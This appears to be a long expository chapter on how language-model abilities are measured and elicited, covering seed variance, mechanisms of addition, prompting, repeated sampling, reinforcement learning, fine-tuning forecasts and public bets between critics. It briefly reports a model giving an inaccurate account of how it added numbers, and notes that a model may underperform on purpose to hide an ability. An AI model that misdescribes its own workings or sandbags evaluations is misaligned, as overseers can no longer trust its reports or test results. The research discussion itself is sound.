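Suppose 40% of training runs succeed at one network size and 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 36% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like emergence, and a 16% chance of seeing the reverse, which looks as if the larger size hurt performance. The researcher could not tell from either result that the chance of success had risen by 20 percentage points.

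Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so the split didn't come from counting only perfect answers. But they found a minimum size below which no seed worked. One-layer networks added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly, but none could handle the longer sums. Successful networks first appeared at three layers, a smaller size than the one at which the most common score jumped.

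The researchers also tested how the grammar rule a network learns varies with its seed. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does, and the other moves the first auxiliary. Both turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" They differ on "The dog that has barked is asleep", which the second rule turns into "Has the dog that barked is asleep?" On such sentences, most of the six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The networks had the same training data, and the seed determined which rule each one learned.

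Their experiment with larger models is less convincing. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds. They then trained each copy on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to 0% and others scored 25% or more. Random guessing gives 25%, so the copies differed mostly in an auxiliary factor, whether they had learned to answer with one of the four options, and less in knowledge. All the copies of a model three times the size learned the answer format from the same mixture.

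One model's failure to learn a task doesn't show that models of its size can't learn it, because a run with a different seed might succeed. If 20% of runs at that size would succeed, five in a row would still all fail about a third of the time, and it would take 14 runs to bring the probability that all fail below 5%. Someone who only wants to know what an existing model can do can ignore seeds and test the model itself. Nobody knows how much the largest language models would vary between seeds, because nobody has trained hundreds of copies of one. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that average loss on ordinary text would vary little and that variation would be greatest for abilities that are just becoming learnable.

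Networks with the same score may also use different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers learn modular addition by either the "Clock" method, which resembles the rotation described above, or a less familiar one called "Pizza". We would need to look inside a network to tell which method it uses.

### How large language models add

A network trained only on sums is likely to learn a method for computing them. Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where sums are rare, so they might add quite differently. Researchers have proposed at least three descriptions of how language models add.

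Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems in which each number was a single token, which for Llama 3 meant numbers up to 1,000. They used activation patching to find the parts of the network that mattered. They ran the model on two problems, copied one internal value from the second run into the first, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to account for most of the correct answers.

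Most of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. One responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when a number was even or when the answer fell into some other pattern. For 226 − 68, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 and another for answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further rules would have to favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that each make the right answer a little more likely.

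In a causal test, switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule lowered accuracy more on problems where the rule applied than on others. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, which makes sense if several rules support each answer. Switching off 25 neurons per layer in Pythia, chosen to match each problem, lowered accuracy almost to zero.

They also examined copies of Pythia saved at different points in training to see if the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The heuristics built up gradually and already explained most of the model's success in the earliest copy they examined, so nothing like grokking seems to have happened after that point. But they chose that copy because it was the first to do arithmetic well, so they would have missed any earlier change of method.

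*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found that each model represents a number by its position on a kind of helix, which combines a line with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

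In this account, a model adds 37 and 45 by rotating around each circle. On the circle for last digits, moving 5 places from 7 leads past 9 to 2. On the circle that repeats every 100, moving 45 places from 37 leads to 82. Even if the model can read the second circle only roughly, as somewhere between 78 and 86, the last digit identifies 82.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its internal representation of that number with the one their formula predicted for the right number. This restored the model's preference for the right answer 86% as well as copying the real representation did. A polynomial with the same number of terms restored it only 37% as well. The helix therefore captures most of the information GPT-J uses to add. The evidence for the rotation is weaker, because they couldn't isolate the step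 in which the model combines the two numbers.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced pathways inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by linking features (patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning) into circuits. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature in the second pathway that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table. Any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to, say, 88 to 97, the answer must be 95. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, rather than the method the researchers had traced.

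The Anthropic researchers tested the circuits they found by suppressing or strengthening features and checking whether the output changed as expected. According to the review, they could make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, but only by making the synonym feature about four times as strong as normal. This suggests that the circuit was real but the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

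A model that only estimates whether a column of digits produces a carry should make most of its mistakes when the column adds up to 9 or 10, on either side of the boundary. Bie and colleagues found many of the errors in long sums there. A model that dropped carries at random would fail just as often on columns that add up to 17. But a column that adds up to 9 is also hard because whether it carries depends on the column to its right. Bie and colleagues also tested different models on much longer numbers, so their result may not apply here.

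### Whether the accounts conflict

The first two studies both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the heuristics and the helix must describe the same networks, and the two descriptions are largely compatible. A neuron that responds when an answer is even follows a simple rule, but it is also what we would expect to see in one small part of the circle that repeats every 2. Similarly, a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to a position on the line. Anthropic's two pathways resemble the large and small circles, although they come from a different model.

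The results of the causal tests are also compatible. Nikankin and colleagues showed that the model depends on certain neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that a certain representation carries most of the information the model uses. The remaining dispute is over whether the parts work together as a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think circular representations are only part of a larger collection of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses. Their evidence for rotation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the two older models.

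*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B, brings the two descriptions closer together. The model answered questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It also represented the months as a circle of 12, but it didn't use that circle for the calculation, unlike the grokked network, which rotated around 113 numbers.

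The researchers confirmed this by copying internal values between problems. When they copied the values for the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied them from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, it tended to answer 14. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, which the model used for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons look like heuristics individually, but they perform the rotation together, in groups that each compute the sum's position on one circle.

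Reuse across four tasks is much better evidence of a general ability than a high score on any one of them. It also suggests that a test of months can understate the ability to add. Llama got 82% of the month questions right when counting forward by at most a year, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. On longer questions it got wrong, such as which month is 20 months after October, copying its internal values into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

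### How far a mechanism generalises

A mechanism found in one model may not exist in another. In the months experiment, Llama turned out not to use the method that small networks learn for modular addition, even though it represents months in a circle. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determined whether circular representations formed. If each token holds three digits, adding long numbers requires sums modulo 1,000, which encourages a model to use circles. If every number fits into one token, several strategies work, and the representations the models learned depended on the training algorithm.

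The range of numbers matters as much as the model. All three accounts of addition in language models come from short sums, and the first two used only numbers that fit into a single token. A model that adds two twelve-digit numbers has to pass carries from one token to the next, and a circle that repeats every 100 can't do that. *Addition in Four Movements* reports that other researchers have found components that handle carries in models with about 7 billion parameters. But such a component may not work at every length. The one-layer networks that Zhao and colleagues trained added 35-digit numbers perfectly but failed at 40 digits.

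Understanding a model's mechanism can show where to look for failures. When Feucht and colleagues copied values from a month question into an addition problem, the model sometimes favoured 114 as well as 14, probably because sums of months are always small and the model never needed to represent the hundreds digit. Its answers about months would not have revealed this, but someone who knew it could predict that values from month questions would be unreliable for larger sums, and then check.

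### When a set of heuristics counts as an ability

Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with a robust algorithm. Using a bag of heuristics shouldn't disqualify a model from really being able to add, though many readers will conclude that it does. Disqualifying it for its method would require a machine to succeed in the human way. The school method also relies on memorised facts. A child learns the sums of all pairs of single digits and a rule for carrying, and with these can add numbers of any length.

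A better test of generality is whether the number of rules has to grow with the size of the problem. The rule that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 works for hundred-digit numbers as well as for 36 + 59, and 100 such rules cover the last digit of every possible sum. But a rule for answers between 150 and 180 covers only those answers, so a model using rules of that kind would need about ten times as many for each extra digit and would eventually run out of neurons. A model could therefore have a general method for last digits but only a limited one for the size of the answer.

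A model can also fail on problems that its rules cover. Nikankin and colleagues expected wrong answers to come from problems with too few matching rules, but those problems had slightly more matching rules on average than the ones the model got right. The rules that applied added less weight to the correct answer. Adding more rules of the same quality might not fix these errors.

Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right, so by most standards it can add two-digit numbers, whatever its method. GPT-J got 80.5%, even though Kantamneni and Tegmark found stronger evidence for rotation in GPT-J than in Llama. A model can use a recognisable algorithm and still carry it out too imprecisely to be reliable.

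## Drawing out abilities with prompts, repeated attempts and extra training

GPT-J scored 80.5% on two-digit sums under one set of test conditions. The same model might do better with worked examples in its prompt, room to write out its steps, or several attempts at each sum. Elicitation is the search for the conditions under which a model performs best.

If a model gets 60% of a large set of new problems right, it can solve at least about that share of such problems, and a better test might show that it can solve more. A first score is therefore usually a lower bound, although luck and contamination can make it too high. On a 20-question test, for example, a model that gets half of such questions right in the long run will score 60% or more about a quarter of the time.

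The more prompts a tester tries, the more luck can inflate the best score. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every prompt. If the results were independent, the best prompt would score about 59% on average. The tester can avoid this error by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure its score.

Test conditions can change the conclusions drawn about many models at once. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models psychological tests, including 14 main questions about what characters in stories believe. Between 16 and 34 models answered all 14 correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the questions.

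### Examples and facts in the prompt

In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at choosing verb forms in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the boy who the teachers know feeds are asleep". Here "feeds" has to agree with "boy", although "teachers" is closer. The result suggested that the models lacked a grammatical ability that people have.

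As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

A few examples could not have taught the models English grammar from scratch, so the models must already have had most of what they needed. The examples might still have taught them a trick, such as matching the verb with the noun in a certain position, but the human participants could have learned the same trick in their own training. Lampinen's result removes the evidence that models are worse than people at this task, but it is weaker evidence about how the models do it.

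A prompt can also supply a missing fact. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that learned "A is B" in training but could not work out that B is A. For example, they could name a celebrity's parent, but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. When the facts were in the prompt, the models reversed them easily. The prompt supplied only the facts, so the models could already reverse them, and the earlier failure must have come from how they stored or retrieved what they had learned.

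### Probabilities instead of answers

Developers train a base model only to continue text, so it may follow a tester's question with another question. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that even if a base model can't answer a false-belief test in the required format, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers may still show the relevant ability.

In the original test, from the early 1980s, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is away. Children then say where Maxi will look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds in the first study chose the blue cupboard, compared with 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

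The book's evidence about probabilities comes from *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), which used 192 versions of 12 such stories. In half of the versions, the character sees the object move, so the right answer is the new place. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". A model counted as correct if it gave the right place a higher probability than the wrong one.

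The table shows how often three OLMo 2 base models favoured the original place, as calculated from the reported accuracies. A model that always kept track of what the character knew would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the fourth.

| Model size | Ending | Character missed the move | Character saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 31% |
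| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 65% |

The largest model's probabilities clearly depended on what the character had seen, and a tester could measure this without asking the model a question. Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored every model by its probabilities, so their study doesn't show how often base models fail when they have to answer in a set format.

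The table also shows how elicitation can mislead. A tester who used only the stories in which the character missed the move, with the "thinks" ending, would have measured 94% accuracy for the middle-sized model. But that model favoured the original place almost as often when the character had watched the object move, which was then the wrong answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people mostly write "thinks" when a belief is false, and that models learn this association. To test the idea, they measured how the internal activity of a further-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model differed between the two endings. When they subtracted this difference, the model did better on the stories in which the character saw the move.

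Contamination probably doesn't explain the results, because searches of the sources in OLMo 2's training data most likely to contain the stories found no copies. The stories do resemble famous versions of the test, so the models may have learned the general pattern.

In *CogBattery*, the probabilities that models gave to their answers were a better guide to whether the answers were right than the confidence the models stated in words.

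### More computation and tools

Writing out its reasoning gives a model working space and lets it do more computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its network.

Extra computation can help even when the model writes nothing before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal calculation before answering. In one test sentence, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars, and the model had to identify what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", which was wrong, but after more it switched to "glow sticks". The extra repetitions added no facts and changed no parameters, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed.

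Success with a tool is harder to interpret because the tool may do the task itself, as with the version of Gemini that ran code to add long numbers. The software around a model, often called a harness, can also change its score a lot, so an improved score reflects the model and the harness together. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions models that failed to cooperate in the card game Hanabi but played reasonably well once a harness made them reason explicitly and verify their steps.

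### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The formula holds for a single problem, because a model that samples its tokens at random starts afresh on each attempt. It can be wrong for an average over many problems. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 1%, but in 100 attempts it would solve only about 43% of the problems.

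Repeated attempts also help only when a person or program can recognise the right answer. A program can test 100 attempts at a piece of code and keep one that works, but a person who needs to know the total of a bill gains little from 100 different totals. One correct answer among many attempts is poor evidence of ability when guessing is easy. On a question with four options, ten random guesses will include the right answer 94% of the time.

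### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether it can also give the model a new skill, and they now test this mainly by giving models repeated attempts at the same problem. If the model could already solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts before reinforcement learning, the training may only have made that success more frequent.

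Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models given extra training did better than base models on a single attempt but worse when both had many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving one problem and a 5% chance of solving another, and training changes these to 90% and 0%. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 7.5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first. Training would have made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

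There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that this training adds skills. A model that never solves a problem correctly never earns a reward for it, so it has no success to learn from. But it might earn rewards on easier problems and combine what it learns from them. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both argued that models do learn new combinations of old skills this way.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, defend this second view with a calculation. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, that chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Training can therefore enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before just by making it more accurate on each step.

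To test this, they invented four systems of symbols. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and a model has to combine moves such as FWD (ad) and BACK (ef). These mean 3 steps forward and 33 steps back, so the answer is 30 steps back, written BACK (ec). They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 problems with one such operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

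Wang and colleagues counted a problem as beyond a model if the model failed all 128 attempts before training. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems in at least one of eight attempts, and their success rate on the problems they solved averaged about 60%, a rise too large to be luck. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

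Their cutoff of 128 attempts is too low to show that a model had no chance of solving a problem before training. At their example success rate of 0.24% per attempt, a model would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The model may therefore have had a small chance of solving some of the problems that seemed impossible.

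The link between single steps and whole problems also fits the opposing view. If success on long problems follows from success on single steps, training may have made the steps more reliable without teaching the models anything new about combining them. Rewards started near zero in training, so the models may have had to learn the individual steps too, but part of the early improvement could have come from learning the required answer format.

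Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a capability. Wang and colleagues accept that the training may add no new knowledge, but call the result a new capability because the model can now solve problems that it almost never solved before. They are right if a capability is what a system can reliably do, though their opponents are also right that the underlying competence may have been there already. To test whether it was, researchers could measure how often the model solves long problems in many thousands of attempts before the extra training. If it succeeds as often as expected from its accuracy on single steps, it could already combine the steps. If it succeeds much less often, and training removes the shortfall, then training taught it to combine them.

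Training can also remove abilities. Llama and Gemma got worse at some single steps they had been good at, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training for the highest average reward. A test after training may therefore understate what the earlier model could do.

### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Researchers can use it to make a forecast when every available model scores at chance, which leaves no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to use only models that still fail at a task to predict how good a model must be to succeed without fine-tuning.

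They measured how good a model was by its loss on ordinary text and described its score on a task with the formula A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the model's loss, E is the point of emergence, B is the score without the ability, and A is how fast the score rises as the loss falls below E. The score stays at B while the loss is above E, then rises in a straight line as the loss falls further.

The researchers used versions of OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than models that only had examples in their prompts, so fine-tuning allowed weaker models to do the task. Fine-tuning on more examples raised the loss at which models began to succeed even further. At equal loss, the shift was the same for models of different sizes.

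Snell and colleagues then fitted a curve to this movement, E(D) = k(log D)ᵅ + C, where E(D) is the loss at which the ability emerges, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants estimated from the results. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.6, and natural logarithms, the ability would emerge at a loss of 2.04 with 6,400 examples, 1.93 with 800 and 1.83 with 100. For a prompt with five examples, the curve gives a predicted loss of 1.68.

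They tested the method on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar. They fitted the curve only to the 3-billion-parameter model and used the larger models to check the prediction. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss at emergence.

Next, they left out the later copies of the small model to see how early a prediction could still succeed. The table compares the computation used to train the first model to beat chance with that used to train the best model in the earliest successful prediction.

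| Benchmark | How far ahead the prediction worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the computation |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is less certain than it looks, because a later prediction, made with more data, narrowly missed the 0.1 limit. Snell and colleagues also contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts, which worked 1,000 times ahead but were for tasks on which the smaller models already did better than chance.

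In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Without fine-tuning, even the 70-billion-parameter model solved just 0.16% of them. From the curve, the researchers predicted that the ability would emerge at a loss about 0.15 below that model's, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss could make the estimated model size wrong by a factor of two or more. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta had not trained a larger LLaMA 2.

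Larger models were also already known to learn all four benchmark tasks. The researchers needed such tasks to check their predictions, but the results don't show what the method predicts when an ability never appears. It might wrongly predict emergence, because fine-tuning can teach a small model a skill that larger models don't pick up from ordinary text.

### When the help supplies the ability

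Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent abilities, which prompts or changes to a model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. The distinction is clear in extreme cases, but fine-tuning can either bring out a latent ability or create an absent one. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up the formation of a new one.

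How much help a model needs is some evidence of how much ability it already has. Balasubramanian and colleagues took the difference between a larger model's internal activity when it reasoned step by step and when it did not, converted it to fit Qwen1.5-7B, and added it while that model worked. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without any training. A version that Qwen's developers had trained further scored 18.2% when prompted to reason step by step. The researchers added the same adjustment for every problem, so it could not have contained the answers, and most of the mathematics must already have been in the smaller model.

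Counting examples is less reliable, because a few examples can contain a lot of information. Fifty sums of single digits cover at most half of the 100 possible pairs. Fifty sums of twelve-digit numbers contain 600 columns of digits, which would usually include all or nearly all of the pairs. A model fine-tuned on the long sums could have learned the whole addition table from them.

Testers can also check whether the improvement spreads to tasks that the help did not cover. If fine-tuning on written sums also improves a model's answers about dates, the two tasks probably share a mechanism. But this doesn't show when the mechanism formed, because newly learned skills can spread too. Testers learn more by training the model on the answer format alone, for example with geography questions, and then testing addition. If its addition scores rise, the training can't have taught it to add.

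The best evidence comes from matched controls, which give similar help without the part that could teach the skill. A tester could fine-tune one copy of a model on correct sums and another on the same sums with shuffled answers. Any improvement in the second copy would come from learning the format or the kinds of answer to expect. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%, and Snell and colleagues think this kind of learning explains much of the small rise they saw in fine-tuned models before emergence. The tester could also train a new network with random weights on the correct sums. If it learned to add as well as the first model, the examples would have been enough to teach addition, and the first model's success would not be evidence that it could already add.

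Researchers who look inside models face the same problem. They often train a small program, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal activity, but a powerful probe may compute the information itself. In one experiment, probes recovered the position of the pieces on an Othello board from a network trained only on lists of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that those probes were complex enough to raise this doubt. Later researchers labelled each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and could then recover the board with much simpler probes. Those probes are much less likely to have computed the board themselves.

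If a model succeeds only after help that could have taught it a skill, its success is weak evidence that it had the skill before. Failure despite such help is good evidence that the skill was missing. If a model fine-tuned on thousands of correct sums still can't add new ones of the same length, and similar models learn to do so from the same data, we have little reason to expect a better prompt to succeed. However, a model may underperform deliberately, so even a thorough search can miss an ability it has.

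## What happened after earlier failures and early successes

In June 2022, two writers drew opposite lessons from the same mistakes by language models. We can now check their forecasts against the models released since then.

In 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published lists of easy questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. When he gave GPT-2 a sentence about someone who puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, it gave the total as five. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander later tried the questions on a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, the newer version got five to seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. It scored 4.5 out of six on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed.

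Alexander described a cycle in which someone releases an impressive system, and a critic finds trivial tasks that it can't do and says they require true intelligence. A few months or years later, a bigger system of the same kind does those tasks, and the critic moves on to slightly harder ones. Alexander therefore expected most such mistakes to disappear within a year or two. He argued that none of the failures on Marcus's lists showed that language models couldn't match people, though he didn't claim that they would.

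In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly. He and his collaborator Ernest Davis had sorted GPT-3's failures into kinds, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. Marcus argued that the newer models got some of the original examples right but still had every kind of failure, because they still had no working model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

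Alexander turned the bet down because he expected Marcus to win it. Their forecasts were compatible, since Alexander's was about questions already on the lists and Marcus's was about new questions of the same kinds. In 2023 a forum user gave GPT-4 the 15 questions from Alexander's essay, and it answered all of them correctly. Marcus's articles could have been in its training data, but they had mostly printed wrong answers. Another user reworded two of the questions and GPT-4 still got them right, which is weak evidence that it had not simply memorised corrected answers. Nobody ran the test Marcus had proposed for the bet.

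### A bet about five pictures

Alexander made a bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought that image generators lacked the understanding to combine the parts of a scene as a prompt described. For example, when a prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, early models put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander's July 2025 essay, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail.

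| Date | Model | Prompts drawn correctly | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Edwin Chen's team of professional graders |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the agreement of the official judge |

The official judge was Gwern, a writer on AI whom the two sides had named in advance. Vitor conceded.

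Alexander was right about the outcome but too optimistic about the speed. He had expected such mistakes to disappear with a few months of research. In September 2022 he claimed victory after counting three scenes as correct, but Chen's team counted only one. Other people were overconfident too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90% in *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), but no model won that year.

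The terms did not require a model to be reliable. A model that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would have had about a 77% chance of meeting them, if the pictures were independent. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did better than the terms required, getting every scene right on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when Marcus asked it for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

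In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts about as hard as those in the bet. Marcus had found one of these, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Memorising the bet's prompts is therefore a poor explanation for the win. But Alexander had found a longer prompt that GPT-4o couldn't draw, in which a fox wearing lipstick held a basketball and read a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder.

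The two men agreed about most of the pictures but disagreed about what caused the failures. Alexander suspects that GPT-4o loses track of a long prompt, as a person might after hearing it once. Marcus thinks it has no general method for combining parts. Marcus's stage prompt can't show who is right, because it is long and asks for animals unlike any in ordinary pictures. A tester could separate these causes by asking for many ordinary objects in one picture and a single five-legged dog in another. Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

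### How people choose their examples

In a supplement to their article, Marcus and Davis explained that they had written their GPT-3 questions to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3. They discarded the questions that it answered reasonably and kept no record of them. GPT-3 got 71 of the remaining 157 right and 70 wrong, and gave flawed answers to 16. Marcus and Davis warned readers that these totals were essentially meaningless.

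Discarding the questions a model answers correctly makes its failures look more common than they are, and showing only its best work makes them look rarer. In 100 independent attempts, a model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 5% of the time each have a 99.4% chance of giving at least one right answer and one wrong one. A critic could therefore find a failure by either model and a company could find a success, but neither example would show which model is better.

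People can correct for much of this by reporting how many attempts they discarded. The blogger nostalgebraist quotes an example from Gwern in the essay *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). Gwern read 50 to 100 poems by the largest GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, but only three to five by GPT-3. These numbers are evidence of improvement, although they depend on one reader's taste and on the work that went into the prompts. Nostalgebraist adds that they don't show whether the failures follow a pattern or are random.

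Alexander's retest had a different problem, because he used only questions an older model had failed. Marcus reports Davis's objection that such a test can't detect backsliding, where a new model fails questions the old one got right. It can also show an improvement that hasn't happened, since a model that chooses its tokens partly at random will get some questions right on a second try. If the six GPT-3 questions had been no harder than the rest of the 157, an unchanged model would have got at least four of them right about a quarter of the time. When Davis tried the full set on a newer version of GPT-3, he found a much more modest improvement and some backsliding. GPT-4 got 15 out of 15 right, which is too many to be luck.

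Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Marcus marked GPT-2 wrong for continuing "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander replied that Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess at the next word. When he instead prompted GPT-3 for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, it gave English.

### Whether scale adds abilities

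Nost predicted in 2021 that larger models would mostly become more reliable at things small models could already do sometimes. On most tasks, GPT-3 had done only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. Nost also gave several sizes of GPT-2 a list of American presidents and checked each model's predictions for the next name. When a small model's top prediction was wrong, the right name was often among its ten most probable ones. A tester who looked only at top predictions could have thought the larger models had learned something new.

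From this, nost expected larger models to write for longer before making a mistake, though the mistakes would make as little sense as before. nost also predicted that the models would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but would remain weak at it compared with their other skills, and that "little will come of it".

Gwern expected much more from scale. Gwern argued that a model that predicted text well enough would have to understand it, because nobody can answer every possible trick question by guessing. Gwern had once doubted that this could happen with a practical amount of text and computation, but took the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as evidence that it could. Nost accepted that a perfect predictor of text would need most human abilities, and that more computation would keep reducing the loss. Nost and Gwern disagreed about whether an affordable reduction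 would make a model noticeably more intelligent.

A model that becomes more accurate at each step can start to complete tasks it almost never completed before, as in Wang and colleagues' example of a five-step problem. Nost could describe this as removing noise, and Gwern could call it a new ability.

Nost's forecast that little would come of abstract reasoning in language models has fared badly, since they have now won medals at international mathematics competitions. But developers also trained these models with reinforcement learning and gave them much more working space, so their success doesn't confirm Gwern's expectation that scale alone would be enough. Nost had already corrected part of the essay in November 2021, after early results from a large set of tasks showed some abilities appearing suddenly in models with about 100 billion parameters.

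### Six months on ARC-AGI-3

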